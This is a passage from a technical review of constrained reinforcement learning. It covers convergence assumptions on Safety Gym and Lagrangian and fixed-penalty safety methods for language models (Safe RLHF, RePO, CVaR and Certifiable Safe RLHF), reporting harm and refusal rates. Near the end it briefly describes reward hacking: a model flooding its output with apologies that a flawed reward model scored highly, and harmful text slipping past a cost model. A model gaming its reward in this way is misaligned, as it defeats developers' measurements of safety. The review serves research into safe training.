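The table compares the assumptions behind the three 2026 proofs with the conditions on Safety Gym.

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | all three | fails |
| Policy class that can represent the necessary behaviour | all three | unverified for networks |
| Accurate inner solutions | augmented Lagrangian and the fastest dual descent method | fails for PPO-style updates |
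| Every state a possible start | augmented Lagrangian and the example class for the quadratic penalty | fails |
| A strictly feasible policy | augmented Lagrangian and dual descent | holds in many tasks |

Positions, speeds and motor commands are continuous, so the number of states and actions is infinite. Dividing them into small cells makes the number finite, but so large that bounds that depend on the number of states become useless. For example, the bound for projected Q-ascent contains the factor 1/ρ², where ρ is the smallest starting probability of any state. With a million equally likely cells, that factor is 10¹². A robot that always starts at rest has ρ = 0, because it never starts in a cell with high speed. The October result removes this assumption, which makes it the most relevant of the three for robots.

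The assumption about the policy class is harder to fix. For the quadratic penalty, it requires that a small change in the parameters can always produce a given slight shift of the agent's visits towards those of the optimal policy. A table of action probabilities can meet this condition, but nobody has shown that a neural network does. A network with 10,000 weights can represent only a small part of the possible behaviours, and it may be unable to represent a blend of two behaviours that it can represent separately.

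The results for log-linear policies hold only if the error is small enough. The augmented Lagrangian result requires a policy class with approximation error of order ε¹⁶. (The May paper prints 1/ε¹⁶, which must be a misprint.) For ε = 0.1, ε¹⁶ is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The October result limits a related error, in predicting future rewards, to only order ε⁴, or 0.0001 for the same ε. Critics on Safety Gym learn from noisy returns and are unlikely to be that accurate.

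A strictly feasible policy, by contrast, often exists, like the nearly idle ones that brought Doggo's cost down to 0.

Even if every assumption held, typical training runs would be too short for the guarantees to apply. For dual descent without a regularised multiplier, the October paper sets the multiplier's step size to 0.0000001 when γ = 0.99, τ = 0.1 and there is one constraint. A discounted cost can exceed its limit by at most 100, so the multiplier would need at least 100,000 updates to rise from 0 to 1. After 500 epochs with one update each, it would have reached at most 0.005.

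## Safety penalties in the training of language models

Researchers have carried the same constrained problem over to language models. The policy is the language model, the starting state is a user's prompt, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward is a score for how helpful the finished response is, and the cost is a score for how harmful it is. A simulator can count collisions exactly, but these two scores usually come from other trained models, which make mistakes. The usual form of the problem is

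maximise E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ d,

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the model at the start of training. The KL term pulls the policy back towards that model with strength β.

The newest experiment, *Safety as a Budget* (Han, November 2026), trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images. It used one Lagrange multiplier to limit harmful help to at most 10% of harmful requests and another to limit refusals to at most 10% of legitimate requests. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, 4.8% of the trained model's responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% after the same training without limits, and the rate was lower in all three seeds. Refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 legitimate requests that look risky. The multipliers reduced the harm rate only to 7.6% until Han corrected the scores used to update them.

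### Safe RLHF

This line of work began with *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. For *Safe RLHF*, annotators ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer may rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another more often on the separate rankings (69% and 67%) than on a single overall one (62%). They also labelled each response as safe or harmful.

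The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings by minimising −log σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where y₁ is the preferred response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cost model minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where y₁ is now the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the responses in order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below, so that zero separates them. PPO then trains the language model on both scores, with a learned multiplier as the penalty weight.

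Dai and colleagues first formulated the constraint to hold for every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because the strict version is hard to guarantee. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The evaluators also found the final model more helpful. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round added new annotations and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses.

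Of the seven fixed penalty weights tested, those of 0.5 or less and those of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier, according to GPT-4.

### When safe responses offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". For example, if one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

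Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) penalises the average of max(0, C) instead of the average of the cost C, so lowering a response's cost further below zero doesn't reduce the penalty. In practice, RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. Safe responses contribute only their reward gradient, while unsafe ones contribute the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, all divided by 1 + λ. After each batch, the penalty weight λ rises by an amount proportional to the average of max(0, C), up to a cap, and it never falls.

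In the two-action example, a limit of 0.25 on each action rules out A. The policy goes to p = 0 once λ exceeds 4/3 and leaves its budget unused. That would be a poor solution for a robot allowed 25 unsafe steps, but it suits a developer who does not want to allow any dangerous responses.

Dividing by 1 + λ limits the penalty's strength. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues multiply the cost term by 1 and the reward term by 0.1. The cost gradient from an unsafe response therefore has at most ten times the weight of the reward gradient from a safe one, however large λ grows. Late in training, RePO behaves much like a fixed penalty whose strength depends on these two scales.

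Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference data for helpfulness and then for safety. The cost model in the table also guided RePO's training. GPT-4o judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
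| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO ended with similar average costs, but 9.4% of responses were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with 3.9% under RePO. This would be expected if safe responses were offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Training curves from five seeds are also consistent with this explanation. Late in training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under RePO.

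RePO and Safe RLHF differed in other settings besides the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the penalty alone. For Llama3.2-3B, the policy's learning rate was two and a half times as high in RePO as in Safe RLHF. Running Safe RLHF with a lower average limit would show how much of the gap between the two methods a safety margin could close.

Some harmful responses are much worse than others, and an average can hide rare severe ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. They require

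∫ w(q) max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost below which a fraction q of the responses fall, and w(q) says how much each part of the distribution matters. With equal weights, the constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration. A model could satisfy it by making ordinary responses much safer while its worst ones got worse. Putting all the weight on the highest costs, an approach known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), largely closes this loophole.

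In tests on Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds, the cost model rated 97% of responses as safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 92% with equal weights. The gain therefore came from emphasizing the worst cases. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and tended to lose to it in comparisons of helpfulness. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's responses in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

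### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on average cost but replaces the learned multiplier with P3O's exact penalty, using a fixed weight λ. Because the penalty applies to the average cost, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and under a limit of 0.5, for example, a response with a cost of 0.05 offsets one with a cost of 0.95.

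The guarantee in the method's name is a theorem about the best policy for this objective. By this theorem, if all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, that policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε. The corrected result doesn't require convexity, unlike the theorem for P3O, but it still assumes that training finds the global optimum and that the cost model's scores are correct.

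Pandit and colleagues also trained a new cost model on 2,500 responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. To separate the effect of the new cost model from that of the fixed penalty, they trained a language model with each combination of cost model and penalty and had people judge the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
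| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| new | learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| new | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone helped more than the fixed penalty alone, and using both helped far more than the sum of their separate effects. The scale of the costs may explain part of this. Safe RLHF's costs can be ten or more units from zero, while the new model's stay between 0 and 1. With the smaller costs, a multiplier with the same learning rate would rise much more slowly and might never become large enough.

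In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred Certifiable Safe RLHF to Safe RLHF in 59% of cases for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half. The method also gave safe responses to 106 of 120 unseen jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence because the method's own cost model scored the responses.

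### When the cost score is wrong

A multiplier can enforce a limit only on the measured cost. Han shows that if a scorer overstates the rate of harm by b, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at d − b. In the two-action example, a scorer that adds 0.1 to every cost brings the policy to p = 0.15. If it adds 0.3, no policy appears feasible, and the multiplier rises to its cap. If it subtracts 0.75 or more, even p = 1 appears feasible, and the multiplier stays at zero.

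Han's scorer, a frozen language model with 4 billion parameters, estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. The 10% limit therefore in effect required a refusal rate of −6%. Because this was impossible, the multiplier kept rising, which discouraged refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. Han corrected the scores with a rising curve fitted to labelled responses, and about 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to about one percentage point.

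A separate problem was that the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), cancelled the effect of the multiplier λ on harmful prompts. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For a harmful prompt, the penalised reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the scored probability of harm. Raising λ from 0 to 4 makes the differences between responses five times larger, but the standard deviation also grows fivefold, so the update stays the same. In three runs with standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the harm rate was 10.2%, no better than without a limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this by standardising reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier, and Han's best results use this method.

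Pandit and colleagues report a much larger bias in Safe RLHF's cost model. In their test on 1,000 responses, it classified all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its 58% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the 85 to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured for their own cost models. The difference may come from the test data or from how each team set the threshold.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the training loss can push a safe response's cost above zero, because the k(k − 1)/2 comparisons among k responses to a prompt outweigh the k safety labels. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with two safety labels, so the balance between comparisons and labels does not change with k. With that loss, the safe response in Pandit and colleagues' example would get a cost of −0.45 and still be classified as safe.

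Training can also exploit errors in the reward or cost model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to apologies. The language model produced more and more of them until training collapsed. A cost model could fail similarly if it gave low scores to harmful text in an unfamiliar style. Neither a multiplier nor a fixed penalty would correct this, because the measured cost would stay under the limit.

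### The pull towards the starting model

The KL term makes such exploitation harder by keeping responses close to those of the starting model. It also steadies the multiplier. For a fixed λ, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^((R − λC)/β),

which changes smoothly with λ. The KL term thus acts like the entropy bonus in the convergence proofs, and the multiplier can settle instead of cycling.

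The pull also means that a fixed weight can be exactly right, but the right weight depends on the starting model. In the two-action example with β = 0.1, λ has to be 1.11 if the starting model chooses A 50% of the time and 1.33 if it chooses A 90% of the time. A small error in λ matters more when the pull is weaker. A weight 0.1 too high lowers p from 0.25 to 0.11 at β = 0.1, but almost eliminates action A at β = 0.01.

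Results with real models are also sensitive to the weight. Pandit and colleagues found that a weight adjusted between 3 and 10 left many jailbreak responses unsafe, while a fixed weight of 30 made all responses safe but many of them unhelpful. These weights are not comparable with Safe RLHF's weights of 1 and 2 because the costs have different units. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task, so it still needs tuning when the multiplier is removed.

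Han tested two fixed weights with Jev, a scorer that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions. A weight of 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, close to the 7.6% of the learned multiplier. A weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no limit at all. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the learned multiplier's benefit ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points across three seeds, so the gap between the two weights could be largely due to chance.

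Evidence on long-term stability is more limited. Han's runs lasted 80 steps, and under the strictest harm limit, 5%, the multiplier was still rising at the end, though it settled in a run of 120 steps. Pandit and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty avoids the instability of multiplier updates, but they tested different weights by comparing finished models, which does not show whether training was steadier.

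They also argue that multiplier methods can guarantee safety only for an average over many policies. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) contradicts this by proving convergence for the final policy in a problem that includes the KL term. As with the robots, such a proof covers only the measured cost, so it cannot rule out harm that the cost model misses.
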